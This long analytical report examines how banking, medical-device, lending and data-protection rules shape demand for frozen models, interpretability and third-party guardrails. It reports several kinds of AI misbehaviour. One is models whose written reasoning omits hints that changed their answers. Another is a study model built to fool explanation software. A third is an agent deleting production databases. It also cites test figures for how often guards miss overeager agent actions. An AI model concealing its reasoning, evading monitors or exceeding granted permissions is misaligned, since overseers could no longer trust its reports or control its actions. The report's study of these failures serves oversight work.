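The best test of SR 11-7 is how banks handled generative AI while the guidance was in force. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, appeared four days before the agencies replaced the guidance. Risk.net surveyed 13 banks and found that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided case by case according to risk.

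Most banks also avoided validating Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. SR 11-7 applied to quantitative models used in decisions, and *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that banks classified Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools. Banks could then give these tools to employees quickly, without asking how they worked. Most people in the industry approved because they feared falling behind. The classification was often reasonable, since drafting an email is fairly low-risk. But SR 11-7 was the strongest validation guidance American banks had, and most of them treated a model they couldn't validate as outside its scope.

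This is evidence against the idea that regulated buyers will refuse software they can't inspect. The two banks that validated might still have pressed developers for information. But a developer that sells to 13 large banks can risk losing two of them, unless the others adopt the same standards.

Some banks instead stop a model from changing by running it themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so a bank can keep a copy for ten years without the developer being able to retire it. The bank can rerun a disputed decision on exactly the same model and examine the model's internals. Goldman Sachs has used Meta's open-weight Llama models for tasks such as extracting information from documents. In December 2025 HSBC agreed to run models from the French developer Mistral on its own systems, which offers much the same control even where the weights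 aren't public.

These choices are weak evidence that validation rules drive purchases. Banks usually give other reasons for hosting models, mainly keeping customers' data inside the bank, and cost can matter too. Goldman also uses closed models from several developers. Freezing a model has drawbacks. A frozen model doesn't get better at resisting new attacks, and nobody outside the bank will fix it. The bank needs its own chips and engineers, and in most cases a validator who has the weights still lacks the training data. The strongest closed models have usually been more capable than the open ones, so a bank that wants to freeze its model typically has to accept a less capable one.

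There is less public evidence about contracts. Lawyers recommend notice of changes and long support, but the agreements between banks and frontier developers are private. The American Banker contributor says that vendors' contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, which suggests that buyers haven't negotiated much protection on liability. There is some evidence of delay, since banks restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts in 2026, but the spread of Copilot shows that banks adopt a tool quickly when they can classify it as low-risk.

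### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

Medical software makers have a stricter regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It authorises a device for a stated use, and a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness usually needs a new submission. For the most common kind of submission, the 510(k), the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. If a device runs on a rented model that the provider can withdraw with 60 days' notice, it could lose that model before the FDA clears the replacement.

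In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. A company that later makes a change the plan covers, in the way the plan describes, doesn't need another submission. The FDA's final guidance for devices that use AI, issued in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. Such a plan could apply, for example, to software that reads nurses' notes and flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

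- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make, such as retraining on notes from new hospitals or adjusting the threshold for an alarm.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set beforehand. It might require that the software catch at least 90% of sepsis cases, with 95% confidence.
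- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together. Retraining and a lower threshold might each be harmless, but both at once could bury nurses in false alarms.

This kind of pass mark is hard to meet. If the retrained software caught 276 of 300 sepsis patients, or 92%, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way. The true rate could be as low as 89%, so the company would fail its own test. At the same success rate, it would need about 700 sepsis patients to show that the software catches more than 90%.

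The plan works well for a company that trains its own model or holds a copy of an open one. A company that rents a frontier model will struggle with the description of modifications, because it doesn't know what the developer will change, and with the protocol, because the developer does the training. It could describe the change as a move to the developer's next version and offer thorough tests, but the FDA wants specific changes that the company can verify, and a whole new general-purpose model is far from specific. The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use. I think these requirements give device makers a stronger reason to choose open-weight models than anything in American bank guidance.

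Few devices have used change control plans so far. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices with AI by mid-2025, mostly for reading medical images. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, estimated that about one in ten of the AI devices cleared in 2025 had a plan. Most makers still lock the model and file again when they want to change it.

Language models have hardly entered this system. In August 2024, the FDA said it had not yet authorised any device that used generative AI or ran on a large language model. In 2025 it said it would look for a way to tag devices built on such models in its public list, so the list had not been a reliable guide to their number. The agency had authorised no generative AI device for mental health when one of its advisory committees met to discuss the subject that November. Europe moved earlier, and in 2025 Prof. Valmed, a German system that answers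 doctors' questions with a language model and a library of checked medical documents, received certification as a medical device.

### Health chatbots that aren't devices

Most people who ask an AI about their health use a product that the FDA doesn't treat as a medical device. Whether a product legally counts as a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, judged largely by the maker's claims. In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents that affect which products count.

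Under its general wellness guidance, the FDA doesn't apply its device requirements to low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. A chatbot that plans meals or suggests a bedtime routine can qualify, but one sold to diagnose depression or adjust insulin can't. A general-purpose assistant with no medical claims usually isn't subject to those requirements either. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

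The other document concerns software that supports clinicians. By law, such software isn't a device if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, works with ordinary medical information, gives recommendations to health professionals and not to patients, and lets those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation. The 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a doctor a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. A chatbot for doctors can therefore stay outside device rules if it shows its evidence well enough.

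The condition about reviewing the basis creates demand for a kind of auditability, but a vendor can meet it by having the system look up medical papers and link to them beside each answer, without revealing why the model favoured one paper over another. *Wan v. OpenAI*, the case about the woman who stopped her epilepsy drug, shows that the line leaves out general chatbots. A company that sold an app for tapering off seizure drugs would probably have to show the FDA that its schedules were safe, but a general chatbot can write the same schedule without that step, and the family has to rely on product liability afterwards.

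Medical device rules therefore give frontier developers a reason to limit what they claim about their models. Banks did something similar when they called Copilot a productivity tool. Both banking and device rules are strict for whatever they cover, and relabeling a product is much easier than changing how its model is trained.

### What developers offered in return

Developers have responded mostly through their terms of service, by selling dated versions, publishing retirement schedules and giving notice. Business customers get more stability than consumers do. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that it was not changing anything at that time for companies using the model through its API. ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI launched for hospitals a month earlier, offers audit logs, a choice of where data is stored and encryption keys that the customer controls.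 None of these measures changes the model itself. Many unregulated software companies also want pinned versions, so regulated buyers are not the only reason developers offer them.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. It cited research, some users' attachment to the models, and the models' possible interests, but the preserved weights could also help with audits. In principle, Anthropic could reload a retired model and rerun it on a payment that went wrong two years earlier, though it did not promise customers or examiners that it would.

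Open-weight models are the clearest response at the level of the model. OpenAI released two in August 2025, partly for organizations that want to run AI on their own infrastructure. Google went further with MedGemma, a family of open models that it trained on medical text and images in 2025. Google advertised that a downloaded copy will not change unexpectedly, unlike a model behind an API, and said this matters particularly in medical applications, which need consistency and reproducibility. Few frontier developers have cited a regulated field's need for a fixed model so plainly when describing their own models.

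MedGemma is still small compared with Google's flagship Gemini models, and Google tells companies to validate it for their own purposes before using it in patient care. Regulated buyers got a separate model that they can freeze, while Google can keep replacing Gemini on its own schedule.

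## Whether duties to explain decisions create demand for interpretability

A lender that keeps its own copy of a model can rerun a disputed decision years later. The rerun will show that the model refuses the applicant, but not why. Many refused applicants in the United States and the European Union have a right to the reasons. If only research on a model's internal workings could supply those reasons, lenders and employers would have to pay for that research.

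### What an applicant can demand

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. These reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a standard quoted in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023). Telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score is not enough. However, the official commentary on Regulation B says lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help applicants.

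The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) told lenders they owed applicants the reasons for a refusal even if their algorithm was too complex for them to identify any. The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, but Regulation B remains in force. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, and none concerns refusal letters.

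In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The leading ruling on this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and gave her a score that showed very good credit.

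The court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The company cannot refuse to explain because the procedure is complex, and giving her a complex formula is not enough, because she has to be able to understand the explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if the data about her had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

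A company can't necessarily avoid a duty to explain a score by having an employee sign off on it. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

EU legislators may narrow these rights. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would turn its ban on most fully automated decisions into a permission with conditions. In October 2026, the national governments agreed their own position, which would let companies treat a request for information as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Parliament had not adopted a position by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's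 *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), so the 2025 ruling still applies.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes using a high-risk system's output, some of which the GDPR may not cover. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives that right. An employer might tell a rejected applicant that its tool scored her CV 64, that it interviewed applicants who scored above 70, and that she lacked a required licence.

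It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. Going by the dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply to credit scoring and recruitment until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that no system falls under Article 86 yet.

### From a score to a refusal letter

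Many lenders use a scorecard, which gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. The commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to turn these points into reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reporting the largest shortfalls.

| Factor | Applicant | Average among people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
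| Share of card limit used | 60 | 125 | −65 |
| Late payments | 95 | 140 | −45 |
| Length of credit history | 90 | 110 | −20 |
| Recent applications for credit | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| Debt repayments compared with income | 130 | 120 | +10 |
| Total | 480 | 600 | −120 |

The letter would name her card use, her late payments and perhaps her short credit history. Regulation B's sample form lists 23 common reasons and leaves a space for others, according to JD Supra's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials*. None of the listed reasons covers how much of her card limit she used, so the lender would have to write that in.

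Machine-learning models are harder to interpret because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a model uses two factors to predict an applicant's chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance is above 12%.

| Card use | Late payments | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 5% |
| Hers | Average | 8% |
| Average | Hers | 7% |
| Hers | Hers | 18% |

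Together her two problems add 13 points to the average applicant's 5%, but separately they add only 3 and 2. Lenders often divide the total using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The method adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Card use adds 3 points if it comes first and 11 if it comes second, so its share is 7. Late payments add 2 or 10, so their share is 6. In general, the share of factor i among n factors is

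φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is any group of the other factors, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the prediction when the factors in S take the applicant's values and the rest take average ones. Thirty factors produce more than a billion groups, so to calculate or estimate the shares quickly, lenders use software such as SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

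The CJEU suggested an even simpler explanation. The applicant's risk would have been 7% with average card use and 8% with an average payment record, so either change would have got her the loan. The lender can learn this by running the model twice more, without looking inside it.

### Why equally accurate models give different reasons

Suppose the share of their card limit that people use closely tracks their total card debt. A lender trains two models that are equally accurate on past loans, but one relies on the share and the other on the debt. Both give the applicant an 18% chance of default. Her denial letter would cite the share of her limit that she uses under the first model, and her debt under the second. Either letter would be accurate in Regulation B's sense, because it names a factor that the model scored. But a higher card limit would lower her predicted risk only under the first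 model.

Marc-Etienne Brunet, Ashton Anderson and Richard Zemel (2022) compared Shapley explanations from models with very similar overall accuracy on three real risk-assessment datasets. Explanations for the same person varied a lot between models and sometimes contradicted each other.

The method of calculation also matters. When software leaves a factor out, it must substitute other values. If it uses values typical of people who resemble the applicant in other ways, it can attribute part of a decision to card debt even when the model doesn't use card debt, because card debt is correlated with card use. A lender that gave this reason would be naming a factor it had not considered.

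A lender could also deliberately mislead explanation software. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) built a model that based its decisions on race, except when it detected the artificial cases that such software generates. The software therefore attributed the model's decisions to harmless factors.

These problems give lenders a reason to want better explanations, but lenders can avoid most of the problems by using a model that people can read directly. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, a team led by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin built a transparent model for home-equity loans that was about as accurate as the opaque ones. A lender whose data fit in a table therefore has little need to pay for interpretability research.

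### When a language model makes the recommendation

Language models are more useful where the evidence is text, such as bank statements, business plans or CVs. They can also write a fluent explanation for any decision, and some lenders and employers will be tempted to copy it into the letter they send the applicant.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint pointing to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. If models explained loan decisions the same way, which this test doesn't establish, most letters to applicants would leave out something that had changed the decision.

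Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR, which evaluates AI models, repeated this kind of test in 2025 with hints that took several steps to use, and the reasoning almost always showed the model using them. But a model can act on a simple prejudice without reasoning through several steps, so this result is less reassuring about discrimination.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) provide the best evidence that interpretability could help a regulated company. They asked language models to choose applicants for interview and added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or sex, favouring Black and female applicants, and instructions to avoid bias didn't reliably help. The models could infer race from clues such as the applicant's college, and their written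 reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks identified the directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised those directions. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and were always under 2.5.

That method removes an influence that someone already suspects, but a refusal letter has to include influences that nobody suspected, and those are much harder to trace. In March 2025, Anthropic published tools that trace some of the steps between a model's input and its output, and applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. The tools gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding even a prompt of a few dozen words took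 a person hours, and a loan file may run to thousands of words.

Developers mostly use interpretability methods to check their own models. Anthropic used them in its September 2025 safety review of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

A lender can learn a lot about a closed model by changing one fact at a time. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) gave language models real mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. With one leading model, Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Suppose a lender changes each of 12 facts in a refused application, one at a time, and runs the original and every changed version nine times to average out randomness. That takes 117 runs, which would cost $2.34 per refusal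 at 2 cents a run. The results would probably be enough for the kind of explanation the CJEU described.

### Who pays for interpretability

The legal duty has created a market for explaining credit models. Zest AI sells American lenders machine-learning credit models and supplies the reasons for each refusal. In 2022, the research group FinRegLab and academics at Stanford tested explanation tools from seven companies, including Zest, on consumer lending. Some tools identified the important factors fairly reliably, but none was best at everything. These companies explain models that predict default from tables of data, and they don't need a frontier developer's help.

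Companies that study the internals of large models have found customers mostly for reasons other than duties to explain decisions. The best known is Goodfire in San Francisco, which raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

| Partner | What Goodfire did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arc Institute, a biology research institute | Looked for biological concepts inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA | Science |
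| Prima Mente, a start-up studying brain disease | Found which signals in blood a model used to detect Alzheimer's disease | Science |
| Rakuten, a Japanese internet company | Built detectors that read a model's internal activity to spot personal information in users' messages | Privacy and cost |

Of the three projects, only Rakuten's clearly involved a legal duty, and it was to protect personal data, not to explain a decision. Rakuten could have used a separate model to read every message, but Goodfire reported that its interpretability-based detectors were much cheaper. They also required no change to how the underlying model was trained. Prima Mente might one day have to satisfy a medical regulator, but it also wanted to know what its model had discovered about the disease. The announcements don't include the prices any of these partners paid.

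Some start-ups aim at regulated buyers. In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a small language model designed to let people trace its output to recognisable concepts and to its training data. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, gave lending as an example, since a lender may consider an applicant's finances but not their race. Offering a product to lenders is weaker evidence of demand than a lender buying it. Amodei's remark that opacity is a legal barrier in mortgage lending is also about sales that developers aren't making.

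The limited penalties for poor explanations also limit what American lenders will pay for better ones. Besides compensation for actual losses, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 for one applicant, or, in a class action, up to the lesser of $500,000 and 1% of the lender's net worth. A lender that sent a million inadequate letters would therefore face at most 50 cents per letter in punitive damages in a class action. The 2026 changes to Regulation B also removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, so lenders now have less legal reason to search a model for proxies for race.

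### Whether the legal standard could rise

Advocates can reply that what the law accepts as an explanation depends on what is possible. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. A court might similarly stop accepting unreliable explanations once companies could buy better ones.

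The wording of the rules could support demand for interpretability. Regulation B requires lenders to give the factors "actually considered", and the CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". A reason that a language model invents afterwards meets neither standard. Lenders can give plausible reasons without consequence because nobody can show when they are false, and better interpretability would make that possible.

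The CJEU requires explanations in plain language, which limits what interpretability could contribute, because a diagram of a model's internal activity would be as useless to an applicant as a formula. Interpretability would be legally useful for letting an expert check the plain reason in the letter. In the Austrian case, the court in Vienna appointed an expert, who wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's. That approach works for a formula, but an expert would need different tools to check a language model, and a regulator or court might pay for them even if lenders would not.

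An applicant's lawyer could most easily make this argument against a lender that uses an open-weight model, because the applicant's expert could examine the same weights. If the expert showed that the model had relied on something the letter left out, other lenders would have to consider whether their own letters would pass the same test. Lenders that rent closed models could find out only with the developer's help. The duty to explain would then lead them to demand interpretability from developers, unless they went back to scorecards.

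## Guardrail, logging and governance software sold by third parties

Software companies sell products that restrict and log what a rented model does, and most of these products work with almost any developer's model.

### What the products do

Guardrails are filters that read a model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. Most are themselves AI models, either small ones trained to recognise harmful text or general ones prompted to judge it. Logging tools, which vendors call observability tools, save each prompt, answer and tool call (a command that an agent sends to other software), along with the model version.

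Permission systems limit what an agent can access. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The agent had used an access token with too many permissions. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, no matter how badly the agent misjudged the task.

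Governance platforms keep an inventory of a company's AI systems, match each one to the rules that apply, and collect evidence for auditors. Vendors increasingly sell these functions together, often in a gateway that every AI request passes through.

Suppose a European bank uses an agent to handle credit applications, and a customer asks it to raise her card limit from €2,000 to €5,000.

| Step | What the software does | Duty it helps the bank meet |
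|---|---|---|
| Her request arrives | Gateway records the time, the customer and the model version | Record-keeping (AI Act, Article 12) |
| She uploads a payslip | Input filter looks for hidden instructions | Resistance to attacks (Article 15) |
| Agent asks for her credit file | Permission system opens her file and nobody else's | Security of personal data (GDPR) |
| Agent recommends a refusal | Workflow tool holds it until an employee agrees or overrules it | Human oversight (Article 14) |
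| Agent drafts the letter | Output filter removes other customers' details | Security of personal data (GDPR) |
| She asks for the reasons | Recorder retrieves the documents and tool calls | Right to an explanation (GDPR) |
| Bank updates its files | Governance platform adds test results and version changes | Technical documentation (Article 11) |

Vendors sell the software partly on this basis. The start-up CalypsoAI advertised its audit logs and policy controls as making it easier to comply with the GDPR and the AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition*. But even if everything in the table worked perfectly, the bank could still refuse her because the agent misread her payslip.

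### How often filters fail

Filters for harmful text seem to have improved quickly. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested five filters on the market and found none good enough for high-stakes use. General models did better when simply asked whether a message was harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised filters caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, about as much as the best general models, and specialised filters typically ran about five times faster. Those tests used only clearly harmful or clearly harmless examples, so the filters would probably do worse on borderline messages.

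General models were still better at detecting jailbreaks, with higher median detection on three of the four datasets, but the closed frontier models among them cost ten to a hundred times as much to run.

False alarm rates vary even more. On text about legal practice, *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured rates from 0% to about 90% depending on the product, with Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails at about 11%. A filter that blocks nothing also scores 0%, so the rate means little without the share of harmful text that got through. Results also don't carry over well from one kind of text to another. A small version of Google's ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on the legal text, but *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guardrail models on a different benchmark, found that the ShieldGemma family blocked large amounts of safe content. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its own filter blocks about 4% to 5% of harmless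 real-world queries. At that rate, a bank that receives 10,000 harmless customer questions a day would turn away 400 to 500.

Checking an agent's actions is harder than checking text. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model approves or blocks actions that a person would otherwise review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing the system on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a tougher outside test of 253 actions, built around cases where the user's permission was ambiguous. BestHub's account is second-hand, and an AI model made the first judgement of each action in the test.

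*OSGuard* (2026) tested DeAction, a guard for agents that operate a computer. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports its makers' own trial of checks that run before each tool call. *GuardianAgentBench* also tested a guardrail.

| Guard | Failures that remained | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode, Anthropic's test | 17% | 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic's auto mode, outside test | 81% | 19.8% of harmless actions |
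| DeAction | 79% | 18% of its alarms |
| RAIL Guard | 67% | No measured loss of completed tasks |
| GuardianAgentBench's guardrail | 80% | 0.5% |

These tests counted different things as failures, so readers can't use the table to rank the guards. It does suggest buyers should expect guards to miss many of an agent's mistakes.

Anthropic's figures also show why vendors tolerate misses. Its fast first check missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are overeager. The first check alone would stop about 93 of those and 840 harmless ones, so nine out of ten alarms would be false. Anthropic therefore added a slower second check, which cuts the false alarms to about 40 but lets ten more overeager actions through.

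### Failures that a filter can't repair

Filters like those Waibl and colleagues tested classify harmful intent and content, but they don't check whether an answer is true. If the bank's agent mistakes a customer's weekly pay for her monthly pay, it will write a polite, well-reasoned refusal that content filters would not flag. Catching the error requires reading the payslip again. A second model could do that, but it may make the same mistake, and the bank would be paying for the job twice. Even a filter that caught the error could only block the letter, and the customer would still need a correct decision.

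Misjudged scope is a different problem, because the same action may be right in one situation and wrong in another. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that it tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The record may not show what the user meant, so the best response is for the agent to ask. Training affects how readily it does so.

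Fixed rules avoid this guesswork. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that cautious businesses should rely more on them, for instance by checking certain conditions before every tool call. But many instructions don't translate into fixed rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the written security rules that programmers give Claude Code with its permission settings. An automated count found a matching setting for only 16.6% of the rules, and human checks suggested that the true share was lower. A setting can block access to a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because that depends on what a file contains.

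Some scope errors are easier to fix with a tool outside the agent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed the command the user had requested without detecting that it would also destroy source code or delete database tables. The paper's tool first runs each command in an isolated copy and shows the approver what changed. Approval with this evidence took about as long as approval without it and cost $0.019 per task instead of $0.017.

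Harm can also build up over steps that are each permitted, such as twenty payments of $4,900 to one supplier by an agent with a $5,000 limit per payment. A daily limit would prevent this, but only if someone had thought to set one. *StepGuard* (2026) trained a guard to judge each step, and 17.5% of the risks the guard missed developed over several steps. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of its false alarms, so a stricter guard would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

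Omissions are even harder to catch. GuardianAgentBench found that the stronger models failed mostly by leaving out a required tool call. A filter that inspects actions can't detect a missing call unless a rule blocks a later step until that call is complete.

### What companies spend and who is buying the vendors

In August, the research company Gartner (2026) forecast that businesses would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. Governance platforms, the segment closest to legal compliance, make up only $275 million of the 2026 figure. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published in February, forecast $492 million in governance spending for 2026, which is more than the August forecast for governance platforms in 2027. The two forecasts may define the market differently. Gartner also sells guides to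 this market, so it benefits from interest in it.

Most of the rest of the $2.8 billion goes to protection against hackers and leaks, which companies would want even without AI laws. The total is about 4% of the $64 billion that Gartner (2026) expects businesses to spend on AI models and platforms in the same year.

Large security companies have bought many of the start-ups.

- Cisco completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence in September 2024, according to Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024). It has since bought Galileo, which evaluates and monitors agents, as its subsidiary Splunk reports.
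- Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025). Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) cites a press estimate of about $500 million. In May 2026 Palo Alto Networks (2026) also closed its purchase of Portkey, which makes a gateway.
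- Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera, which makes filters, in September 2025. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* reports that Check Point expected to complete the deal by the end of that year.
- F5 (2025) completed its purchase of CalypsoAI in September 2025. The price was $180 million, and F5 expected no material effect on its revenue, according to SMEStreet's *F5 to Acquire CalypsoAI to Bring Advanced AI Guardrails to Large Enterprises*.

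The prices show that established companies expect this market to grow, but they are weaker evidence of current sales, particularly for CalypsoAI. These companies also have a commercial reason to make the choice of underlying model matter less. Cisco, for example, advertises controls that work consistently across many developers' models, unlike the safety measures built into each one.

### What developers include with their models

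Frontier developers and cloud companies sell much of the same software. OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers a compliance API, which exports records of employees' conversations to the customer's own archiving and monitoring tools. Amazon sells its Bedrock Guardrails alongside the models it hosts. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses, and plans to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for running agents. It also promised reports that help customers document testing and meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations". These tests and records respond directly to the kind of demand that legal duties create.

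According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, in August 2026 the company turned on its permission classifier by default for most individual and team plans and stopped charging for the extra computing it uses. Large enterprises and cloud customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. Anthropic built the classifier mainly for convenience, because users were approving 93% of permission requests and many had stopped paying attention. If developers give controls away to attract programmers, a bank with a legal duty to control its AI also gets them free, and the developer earns nothing extra from that duty.

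### Substitute or measuring instrument

A filter reduces what a buyer would pay for a better model in proportion to the harm it stops. Suppose an agent's unauthorised actions cost a company $100,000 a year, and a better model would halve them. Without a filter, the better model is worth up to $50,000 a year. A filter that misses 17% of those actions cuts the losses to $17,000, so the better model is worth only $8,500. If the filter misses 81%, the better model is still worth $40,500. This assumes the filter works equally well with both models.

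Filters seem to meet most of the demand for models that don't write harmful text, since the best ones catch over 90% of such text. They seem to meet much less of the demand for agents that stay within their instructions.

The same software partly determines whether that remaining demand reaches a developer, because buyers can use it to compare models. CalypsoAI publishes a leaderboard that scores models on security (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and a gateway can send the same requests to two models, which makes switching easier. OpenAI says that more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo, and an analyst quoted in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) sees this as proof that large companies already require testing before agents go into use. However, a company that finds a weakness with such a tool can usually fix it faster by adding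 a filter, often from the same vendor, than by changing models.

The test also has to separate the model's behaviour from the guardrail's. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that a guardrail's share of the refusals credited to it ranged from 0% to 99%, with the model producing the rest. A buyer who sees only the total could pay for a guardrail that adds almost nothing, or credit a weak model with refusals the guardrail produced.

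Current evidence favours the substitute reading. Vendors can point to products, prices and acquisitions, but there is little public evidence of a company switching AI developers because of what its monitoring software found. Secrecy about contracts may partly explain this lack of evidence. Even Jesús Santos, co-founder of Harbor, a start-up that monitors, blocks and insures agents, told Exame that he doesn't know what terms model suppliers give their large customers (*Startup capta US$ 10 milhões para monitorar agentes de IA*, 2026).

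Four kinds of private data could settle the question.

- Requests for proposals would show whether buyers set a maximum rate of unauthorised actions for the model itself, with filters switched off, or ask only for logs and guardrails.
- Gateway records would show how much traffic companies moved to another model after finding failures, and whether they accepted a higher price.
- Budgets would show whether companies spend less on filters after adopting a more reliable model. If they do, developers could compete for that money by training better models.
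- Warranties would show who pays for an agent's mistakes. Software Strategies Blog, citing Gartner, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cover some claims over their models' outputs but that neither yet guarantees transactions carried out by agents. A developer that did so would have a defendant's reason to train for fewer wrong payments.

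## What GDPR and earlier liability rules did to engineering

Most legal duties aimed at AI are too new to show how companies respond to them. The GDPR, however, has applied since May 2018, and manufacturers have faced product liability for decades. The GDPR's wording resembles the AI Act's. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data through "appropriate" measures, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The GDPR's largest fines are €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

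### What companies spent and what they cut

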